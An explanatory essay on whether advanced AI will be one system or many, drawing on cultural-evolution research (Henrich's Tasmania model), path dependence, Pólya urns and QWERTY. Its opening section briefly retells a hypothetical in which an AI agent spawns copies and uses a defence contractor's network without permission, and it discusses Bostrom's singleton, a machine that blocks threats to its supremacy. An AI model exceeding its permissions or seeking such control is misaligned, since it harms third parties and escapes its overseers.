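# Human intelligence as a collective, path-dependent product, and whether advanced AI will be one system or many

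## What does it mean to ask whether AI will be one or many?

Human knowledge is the work of many people over many generations. Nobody could have worked out modern medicine or mathematics alone, and what each generation could discover depended on what earlier ones had left behind. Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will grow in the same way. Some expect plural AI, in which many systems with different knowledge, goals or controllers divide work and compete much as people do. Others expect monolithic AI, in which whatever separate systems learn ends up in a single system. Their arguments draw on economics, the history of science, the philosophy of mind and machine learning, and the answer matters for how governments might regulate AI and what safety researchers ought to test.

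An exchange in late 2025 shows the two intuitions plainly. Séb Krier, Google DeepMind's policy lead for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks people do), posted some "half-baked thoughts" on social media, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in full in *Séb Krier* (2025). Krier wrote that people overrate individual intelligence. He granted that smarter individuals help, but said most innovations come from social organisation, where people cooperate, and markets, where they compete. So he thought it was probably wrong to expect one AI model to do all the work and produce every new idea, since running a model costs money and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. He expected a lot more progress from better ways of organising models into groups, which would need rules and ways to settle conflicts,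 as human groups do. He also expected most of the economic value to come from products that people build on top of models.

An earlier post of his, which the blog New Savanna reprinted in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), objects to the picture of AGI as a "singular entity" and likens it to a stock market or a government bureaucracy. He argued that one regulator cannot write a single set of safety rules for intelligence, just as one cannot for "the economy". He added what he called a Hayekian reason, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, where he spoke for himself and not for DeepMind. Much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, so he doubts that one giant model could guess it all. He did not predict complete decentralisation, and pointed to Walmart as a firm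 that gains hugely from its scale.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied in *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that humans collaborate because no one can hold all knowledge or copy what they have learned directly into another person's brain. If AI systems can merge, he thought, they will have no more use for markets and contracts among themselves than the two halves of a brain do.

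This dispute is partly about what will happen and partly about how to count AI systems. Krier's prediction about products could come true even if every product ran on the same model. The "one mega model" that Gietelink Oldenziel expects companies to train could run as millions of copies, each with a different job. Both predictions could therefore come true in the same world, and the two men could still disagree about whether it contained one AI or many.

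### Models, weights, instances and contexts

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. An architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and a set of weights (the numbers used in them, often many billions) define the function. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. A developer can copy the weights to another computer like any other data.

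To produce an answer, a computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes each list through a stack of layers, each of which applies its own weights, and then calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights stay the same throughout, but the context grows. The context is the text and data the model can use while it works: the user's question, any documents, the developer's standing instructions and the answer so far. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context.

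Two instances of one model share every weight, but if one has just read a murder trial and the other a recipe, they have little else in common at that moment. At each layer, the model uses stored information about the earlier tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates how much with Llama 3 70B, which it puts at less than a twentieth of the size of the largest systems. At the 101st token of a text, each prediction draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

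We can't find the number of instances by counting machines, because one conversation may run first in New York, then in Texas and then in California, while a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation wherever the computing happens. The virtual instance is the more useful unit for counting because only it has its own context. Some services, however, switch models partway through a conversation, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that a user talks to an entity tied to the thread of the conversation, which therefore survives such a switch. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance and accept that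 switching models brings in a second individual, though they allow that no single answer may be clearly correct.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the kind of system he expects the industry to build. The computers used to train it could then run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. These copies could work independently on unrelated tasks or all together on one, and developers might fine-tune some groups of them (train them a little further, which changes their weights) for particular jobs. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that describes both one thing, the country, and many, its inhabitants. Counting sets of weights gives one system, or a handful after fine-tuning, while counting contexts gives millions, and both answers are correct.

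Ordinary speech hides the choice of what to count as one AI. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, the field's founding document, described a research programme, whereas people now talk of "an AI", "several AIs" and what "the AI wants", as though it were obvious where one AI stops and the next begins.

### Four senses of "one"

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A man lets a Claude agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, sends out a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents to probe the router and nearby access points, and coordinates with the Alexa that runs the house. Three months later the FBI is at the door because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. We could count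 the AI actors in this story by model type, by instance, or by separate set of goals, and each method gives a different total.

The question "one or many?" has at least four meanings, and any of them can be true without the others.

AI could be one model, with every instance running from a single set of weights. Whoever holds the files can check this directly.

AI could also form one body of knowledge and opinion. Models from different companies might contain the same knowledge, have the same gaps, and produce similar opinions on questions that divide people, without anyone planning it. The relevant measure is homogeneity, or how similar the outputs are across different models or repeated runs of one model.

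Being one agent is a stronger condition, because it requires common goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the test with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to whatever Betty has done, and the law must treat the pair as one agent and punish both. Copies of an AI model could be one agent or many, even with identical weights, because an instance's goals also depend on its instructions and context.

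Finally, AI could have one controller: a person, a company, a state or conceivably an AI system that decides what all the others may do. Control is separate from shared goals, since one controller could direct AIs with different goals. Arbel and colleagues make this distinction in legal terms. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI to the human who answers for it, and "thick" identity picks out AI agents by their goals. Amodei makes a similar distinction in his list of the dangers of a "country of geniuses", where the country's own goals are one item and its control by a dictator or a rogue company is another.

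Suppose that five rival companies each train a model from scratch. The models have different weights, and no company controls another. But all five models learned from much the same internet text, and when people ask them to recommend a novel, explain a rash or judge a tax proposal, their answers are nearly interchangeable. There are five models, at least five controllers and any number of agents, but one body of opinion. A mistake in what the models share would appear in all five products at once, and asking a second company's model would not give a user a truly independent opinion.

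The senses come apart in other ways too:

| Case | One model? | One body of knowledge and opinion? | One agent? | One controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rival companies whose models answer alike | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two instances of one model, one bargaining for a buyer and one for a seller | Yes | Largely | No | Disputable |
| Different models that one firm sets to work on a single project | No | Partly | Perhaps | Yes |
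| A world government that oversees many unlike AI systems | No | No | No | Yes |

The second row includes the word "disputable" because a developer usually sets the limits on what its model will do, while each customer sets the task. Control and agreement in opinion both come in degrees.

Arguments about whether AI will be one or many often switch between senses of the question. A company may find it cheapest to train one very large model, but that alone does not give the model's instances common goals. Similar answers from rival systems also don't show who will end up in charge of those systems. The usual terms don't keep these senses separate. Krier and four co-authors, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Séb Krier, continued*, contrast a "monolithic" AGI with a "patchwork" AGI, in which general ability first appears in groups of agents that lack it individually. Such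 a patchwork could still run on one company's model.

### The singleton

Discussions of a single dominant AI often use the word "singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

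The definition concerns control, and Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. That machine might stay almost out of sight and enforce only a few background conditions, and it might deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if this served its ends. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

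In Bostrom's account, a singleton could form without a ruler if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values or goals. He would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense, so shared goals would amount to shared control. Similar answers about novels and rashes would not be enough for the five companies above to qualify, because the systems' goals have to converge. In 2005, Bostrom thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he called the question open.

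### Path dependence and diversity

People who expect plural AI often argue that human knowledge is path-dependent, meaning that it might have developed differently if different accidents had occurred. The economist Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when remote events, some of them mostly chance, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the layout of the typewriter keyboard. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David later gave a stricter definition, in which a path-dependent process is a random process that is non-ergodic, so the long-run odds of each result depend on the process's history. In an ergodic process, those odds are the same whatever happened at the start.

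In a toy market, customers come into a shop one at a time to buy a keyboard of type A or type B. Each has a favourite but will buy the other type once it is three sales ahead, because by then more typists know it. Suppose six customers come in, three who prefer A and three who prefer B. If those who prefer A arrive first, A goes three ahead, the others buy A as well, and A's lead can only grow. If those who prefer B arrive first, B wins in the same way. If the two groups alternate, neither type ever leads by more than one, and either could still win. The outcomes differ only because the same customers arrive in a different order.

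This market also shows lock-in, where a process stays with an early choice because leaving it has become costly. David distinguishes lock-in from path dependence, since some path-dependent processes lock in and others do not. David (2005) also distinguishes path dependence from lock-in to an inefficient result, meaning one that people could improve on without making anybody worse off. The economist Peter Klein (2007) points out in *Paul David on Path Dependence* that the facts of the keyboard story are disputed, but the definition does not depend on them.

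Diversity, unlike path dependence, is the variety that exists at one time among the members of a group, whether they are people, theories or AI models. If the toy market keeps running, with each new customer equally likely to favour A or B, one type will eventually go three ahead, on average after nine customers, and from then on everybody will buy it. If the market were rerun a thousand times, about half the runs would end with A and half with B. The outcome is as path-dependent as it could be, but no diversity is left within any one run. Diversity can also exist without path dependence. Farmers in different valleys may grow different crops because their soils differ, and each valley would end up with the same crops however often history restarted.

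Evidence that knowledge depends on its history doesn't show that it will stay varied, because everyone may share the same history. When companies train on the same web pages, hire from one another and copy one another's methods, an accident in one company's early work could shape every later model in the industry and still leave the models nearly identical. Such accidents will produce lasting variety only if some companies develop separately or something rewards them for being different.

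## How much of human intelligence is collective?

Krier's remark that people overrate individual intelligence echoes work in anthropology. The main claim of that work is that humans owe most of their abilities to techniques that earlier people worked out and passed on, and that no single person, however clever, could reinvent more than a few of them. The evidence comes from island toolkits, laboratory games and a mathematical model of how skills disappear, and archaeologists dispute much of it. Psychologists have separately asked whether a group has an intelligence of its own that its members' test scores don't predict.

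### How culture accumulates

The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools were used only for making arrows. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) uses this arrow-making as an example of a skill that learners can't easily work out for themselves, because small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers make the arrow perform much worse. The arrows are a product of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent.

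Cumulative culture depends first on faithful copying. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, a wheel that can turn only forwards. If children learn a technique accurately, their generation can build on the last improvement instead of having to begin again. Small improvements can then add up, even when they come from lucky mistakes, as long as other people notice the better result and imitate it.

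People also combine existing techniques. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich treat a society as a "collective brain" whose inventions come from luck, small improvements and combinations of different people's ideas. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) builds this into a mathematical model in which separate populations invent things and migrants bring the inventions together. In this model, small changes in a population's size have disproportionate effects on how many techniques it has.

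Groups can also lose skills they once had. The settlers of the Torres Islands, in the far north of Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century, Henrich writes, their descendants had only bamboo catamarans, which were too flimsy for fishing or long voyages, though they still had the materials for better boats. When few people have a skill, a few deaths or poor copying may be enough for the group to lose it.

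### Henrich's model of skill loss

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about 24 items by the time Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. Some of the difference seems to come from the Tasmanians losing tools they once had. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools became somewhat finer.

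Henrich's explanation doesn't require any difference in people's brains. His model has a population of N learners, each with some level of skill, z, at a task such as making nets. In each generation, everybody tries to copy the single best practitioner. Most end up worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich draws their results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The average skill of the population then changes from one generation to the next by

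Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is the distance between the best practitioner's skill and the peak of the curve, or roughly how much a typical learner loses in copying. β is the spread of the curve, or how much learners' results differ. N is the number of learners, ln N is its natural logarithm, and ε is a constant, about 0.577.

The equation combines two steps. First, learners copy the best of N people, whose skill exceeds the average by β ln N. Second, the typical copy falls short of the best by α, although a long upper tail of unusually good copies raises the average copy by εβ. Average skill grows if β ln N is greater than the net loss in the second step, α − εβ.

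Suppose α is 8 and β is 1. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by nearly 0.9 per generation, but with 1,000 it falls by about 0.5. The break-even population is e^(α/β − ε), or about 1,670 people. For an easier skill, with α at 5, the break-even population is 83, and the same fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 only slows the improvement. Henrich can therefore explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools improved while harder crafts disappeared.

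Because N enters through a logarithm, going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 helps as much as going from one million to two million. Variety among learners also helps, because if they misunderstand the expert in different ways, one of them may stumble on an improvement worth copying.

N is the number of people who can learn a given skill from one another, not the number in a census. Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and gets about 800 after excluding children, the sex that doesn't practise the skill, and people too old to take up new practices. Before the sea rose, N would have included people on the mainland.

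He also compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and just as maritime. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, so a harsh climate alone doesn't explain why the Tasmanians lacked them. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large, and it stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

### Objections to the model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that real learners don't all copy the best practitioner. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where everybody learns only from a parent, or copies whatever most people do, population size makes no difference to skill. Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for the loss of an expert by practising more, and that a community whose net fishing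 gets slightly worse may accept smaller catches.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Change is slower, but the break-even population stays the same unless p is exactly zero, which they argue is rare. Aka foragers in central Africa tell researchers that they learned most skills from a parent, yet the same study describes boys learning to hunt from great elephant hunters. A bow with a bad string is useless, not just 10% worse, so practice doesn't always rescue a failing skill either.

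I think their argument is stronger, because the model requires only a little copying of experts and the field evidence shows at least that much. The result also holds without the lopsided curve. An earlier paper by Vaesen, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found much the same pattern with an ordinary bell curve, though with a somewhat lower risk of loss.

The critics have a stronger case on Tasmania itself. Vaesen and colleagues write that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on something rough. The model implies that the hardest skills should be lost first, but after giving up bone points, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. Henrich had suggested that people used bone tools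 to sew warm clothing. If so, they may have lost a more demanding craft as well, but this is an inference. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that the theory depends little on it. That may be true, but the theory's best-known example now supports it only weakly.

### Counting tools

Islands make it easier to test the theory, because the sea limits how many people can learn from one another. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool and the working parts in each. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counts as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which counts as 16.

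Larger populations had more types of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 types of tools. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 types, which is 250 times the population but five and a half times the number of types. The relationship is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 19 types for 8,000 people, while Yap had 43 for fewer than 5,000. Ten societies are also a small sample, and Hawaii's population is far larger than those of the other nine.

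Elsewhere the results are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported it, including Kline and Boyd's. Collard, who co-wrote that critique, had also found support for the population-size explanation. His 2013 study with Ruttle and colleagues, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covered 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger groups had more kinds of tool and more complex tools. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports that among hunter-gatherers in North America, Collard's team found richer toolkits where the food supply was riskier. People who may starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialised gear. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers support the food-risk explanation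 and contradict Henrich's.

Henrich and colleagues answer that several of the negative studies reuse the same or similar data, and that all of them count the wrong population. Hunter-gatherer bands on a continent trade, visit and marry across group boundaries, so the census size of one group says little about how many people its members learn from. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can blame any negative result on contacts that nobody measured. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that the error could be large, because the effective population can be far smaller than the headcount when many people learn from one teacher.

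Specialisation could also explain the positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally mends a plough. Neither of the two supporting studies in Vaesen's count controlled for this. The tool counts therefore show that larger populations often have richer technology in farming and island societies, but they don't show that Henrich's mechanism is the reason.

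### Experiments on group size and contact

Laboratory experiments can control how many people each learner sees. In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna and colleagues ran chains of ten "generations", in which each set of participants learned from the set before. In one experiment, participants had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. They improved over the generations when they could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. The skill decayed in both conditions, but faster when learners saw only one predecessor. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

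Having more people to learn from doesn't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when participants saw one predecessor's work, and even then they improved about as much as those of people practising alone. Participants with more predecessors had better planes to copy, but the paper suggests that they had too much to hold in mind and so copied less selectively. The benefit of a large group therefore depends on whether its members can pick out what is worth learning.

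A larger problem is that groups can make less progress when every member sees everything the others find. Maxime Derex and Boyd, in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), compared groups of equal size on a computer task in which players combined ingredients to make remedies for a virus. In fully connected groups, each player could see what all the others had found. Partly connected groups were split into smaller subgroups that had only occasional contact. The partly connected groups reached complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

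The task had more than one route to a good remedy, and the best remedies required products from different routes. If one player in a fully connected group makes early progress along route A, the others may see the score and copy that player. Each decision to copy is reasonable, but once everyone is on route A, nobody is exploring route B, and the group lacks half of what it needs. In a divided group, one subgroup may follow route A and another route B, and they can combine their products when they meet.

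Full sharing therefore has a drawback even if sharing takes no effort and everyone wants the group to succeed. It spreads the best current answer quickly, but it can remove the alternatives before anyone knows how good they are. Complete isolation would be no better, because nobody could combine the products of A and B. The size of the drawback depends on the problem. If there were only one route, the divided subgroups would mostly waste time rediscovering the same things. Simulated networks of scientists show a similar trade-off.

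### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single general factor, which IQ tests try to measure. Anita Woolley and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), looked for the same pattern in teams. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. One factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in the groups' scores. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions in photographs of eyes, when a few people didn't dominate the conversation, and when more members were women.

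Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). Across their three studies of 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and neither the number of women nor equal turn-taking helped. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed published data and doubted that there was a single factor at all. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It found the factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The pooled sample is much larger than the critics', but the 2021 paper isn't an independent replication, since Woolley co-wrote it.

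The dispute is about why some groups do better than others, which is a narrower question than the phrase "collective intelligence" suggests. Even if Bates and Gupta are right that the cleverest people make the best teams, a team could still solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, which is what collective intelligence means here. We also can't learn much about what a society can build up over a thousand years from an hour of teamwork among strangers.

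### Did individual reasoning come first?

Copying an arrow that takes 14 steps to make requires individual intelligence, and chimpanzees don't have enough of it. Steven Pinker, in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), argues that humans evolved to survive by working out cause and effect, cooperating, and using language to share what they learned. On this view culture is largely a product of reasoning, though Pinker thinks that intelligence, language and social life evolved together and strengthened one another. At the other extreme, a forum essay called *Limits to Learning* claims that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none", and that nearly everything else is imitation.

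The Tasmanian model can't be used to decide between these views, because it assumes that all humans have the same mental abilities. It is meant to explain why some human groups have better tools than others, not why humans have cumulative culture and chimpanzees have so little of it. An explanation of that difference could well begin with the brain.

Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested this more directly by giving the same problems to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but much better on problems that required learning from others or understanding their intentions. This suggests that a talent for social learning appears earlier in childhood than any large advantage in reasoning about objects. Such an advantage could still develop later, as the ability to do algebra does.

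The archaeological record doesn't favour a sudden improvement in the brain. Signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, then disappear and return much later, as *The acheulean handaxe* points out, and a lasting genetic improvement shouldn't produce behaviour that comes and goes. Population size doesn't explain the pattern neatly either. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when many of these signs appeared.

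In a 2019 experiment, Derex and colleagues tested how much understanding people need to improve a technology. Participants adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, then passed their last settings to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants understood the physics no better than the first. Trial, error and copying were enough to improve a wheel with four movable weights. Calculus would be much harder to arrive at that way, and individual reasoning may matter most in mathematics, even though every mathematician starts from numerals and notation that other people invented.

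## Would human knowledge have come out the same if history were rerun?

The notation and unsolved problems that a mathematician inherits depend on what earlier people happened to work on. If those people had worked on other things, we might now know different things, or much the same things learned in a different order. Which of these is true affects what we should expect of AI systems that learn separately. They should end up with the same body of knowledge if inquiry tends towards a single result, even if nobody combines them, but they could stay different if inquiry can lead to several.

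Nobody can rerun history, but mathematicians have worked out how accidents accumulate when early events change the odds of later ones, and the simplest example uses coloured balls.

### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The process is called a Pólya urn, after the mathematician George Pólya.

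The first ball is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the second is red with probability 2/3. If the second is also red, the third is red with probability 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The probability of three heads in a row with a fair coin is only 1/8, because earlier tosses don't affect later ones.

Three draws can produce zero, one, two or three reds, all with equal probability. Red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two reds also have probability 1/12 each, so the probability of exactly two reds is 1/4. For n draws, any particular order with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of getting k reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is.

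As the drawing continues, the share of red settles to a fixed value. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate text, proves that this value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. After 1,000 draws, the share of red is between 47% and 53% only about 6% of the time, whereas the share of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is in that range about 95% of the time.

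The early draws matter most. If the first three balls drawn are red, red has a 15/16 chance of ending up in the majority. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Red balls have no advantage over white ones, though a historian who came across an urn that was 90% red might look for one.

The Pólya urn is path-dependent, but it doesn't lock in, because both colours keep coming up. Lock-in needs stronger feedback. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour, so that with two reds and one white the next ball is red with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3. Eventually, every ball drawn will be the same colour. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) credits the proof to Rubin.

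### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how sensible choices by individual buyers could produce the same kind of lock-in. He set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of a much-cited 1989 article. In the keyboard shop described earlier, which is a simple version of the model, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A technology can become more valuable with each adopter because makers learn from experience or users benefit from compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge (the distance between the rails) if connecting lines use it too.

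In Arthur's model, a buyer who naturally prefers A values A at a + r·n(A) and B at b + r·n(B), where a and b are the buyer's own valuations, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value each adopter adds. This buyer chooses B once B leads by more than (a − b)/r adopters. The same reasoning applies to buyers who prefer B.

In the keyboard shop, both groups had equally strong preferences. Suppose instead that A's fans value A 2.5 more than B, that B's fans value B 5.5 more than A, and that each earlier adopter adds 1 to the value of the keyboard they chose. Then A's fans will buy B once it leads by three, and B's fans will buy A once it leads by six. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so the probability that A gets six ahead before it falls three behind is 3/(3 + 6), or 1/3.

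B therefore wins in two-thirds of histories. It is also the better technology for everyone to share, because A's fans lose less by using B than B's fans lose by using A. In the other third, the market locks into the worse technology even though every buyer made the best choice available at the time.

All this depends on adoption making a technology more attractive. If adoption made no difference, A and B would each end up with about half the market. The same would happen if adoption made a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because the best dam sites are taken. Early accidents average out in both cases. Arthur also notes that two technologies may share a market if the benefits of adoption level off.

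Arthur thought this should make historians cautious. Petrol cars gained a small lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two temporarily better petrol designs appeared. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur suggested that steam might have been the better technology with the same development. This is hard to check because nobody has developed steam cars to the same extent.

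### Eight histories of the same songs

The nearest thing to a rerun is an experiment on pop music. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the rest randomly to one of eight "worlds", where participants could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time.

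The experiment measured each song's quality by its share of downloads among participants who couldn't see other people's choices. "Quality" here means only how much this audience liked a song when choosing independently.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the independent group. Different worlds also had different hits. Each world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads across 48 songs, so luck alone would have produced some variation. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and compared the halves. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between these halves. In the second experiment, the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of shuffling them, and both the inequality between songs and the variation between worlds increased.

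The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, in the *New York Times* in 2007. The song came 26th out of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

Early accidents probably matter more in music than in most other fields. A song becomes a hit because people choose it, but a bridge can collapse even if engineers like its design, and an experiment can contradict a popular theory. The music results show that people with the same tastes can produce different cultures, but other kinds of knowledge may not vary as much.

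### Is QWERTY a costly mistake?

Buyers of technology have more reason than music fans to notice a bad choice, because a better machine saves them money. The dispute over QWERTY is about whether they can still get stuck with a worse one. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) summarises David's three reasons why typists stayed with QWERTY. Typists' skills had to match the machines in offices, a common layout made training and hiring cheaper, and people found it hard to unlearn a layout they knew. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

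That conclusion holds only if a better system existed. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival keyboard layout in 1936, and the US Navy tested it during the Second World War. The reported gain in output was about 74% (Library of Congress, 2023).

*The Fable of the Keys*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their Reason article *Typing Errors* (1996) explained their objections to a Navy study that favored the Dvorak keyboard. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a 75% gain. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging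 the first four tests, instead of using only the first, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had run this one himself.

That later researcher, Earle Strong, tested the keyboards again for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists trained on the new layout for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and the government kept QWERTY.

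Kay replies that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis themselves put Dvorak typists ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. He argues that advantages of that size should win in ordinary competition unless something prevents people from switching. He is right that QWERTY's survival needs an explanation, but the disagreement is also about how much typists lose by using it. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, it takes 2,000 hours of typing to make up the lost time, or about a year of full-time work. Somebody who types for an hour a day would need more than five years, so people may be locked in to QWERTY without losing much.

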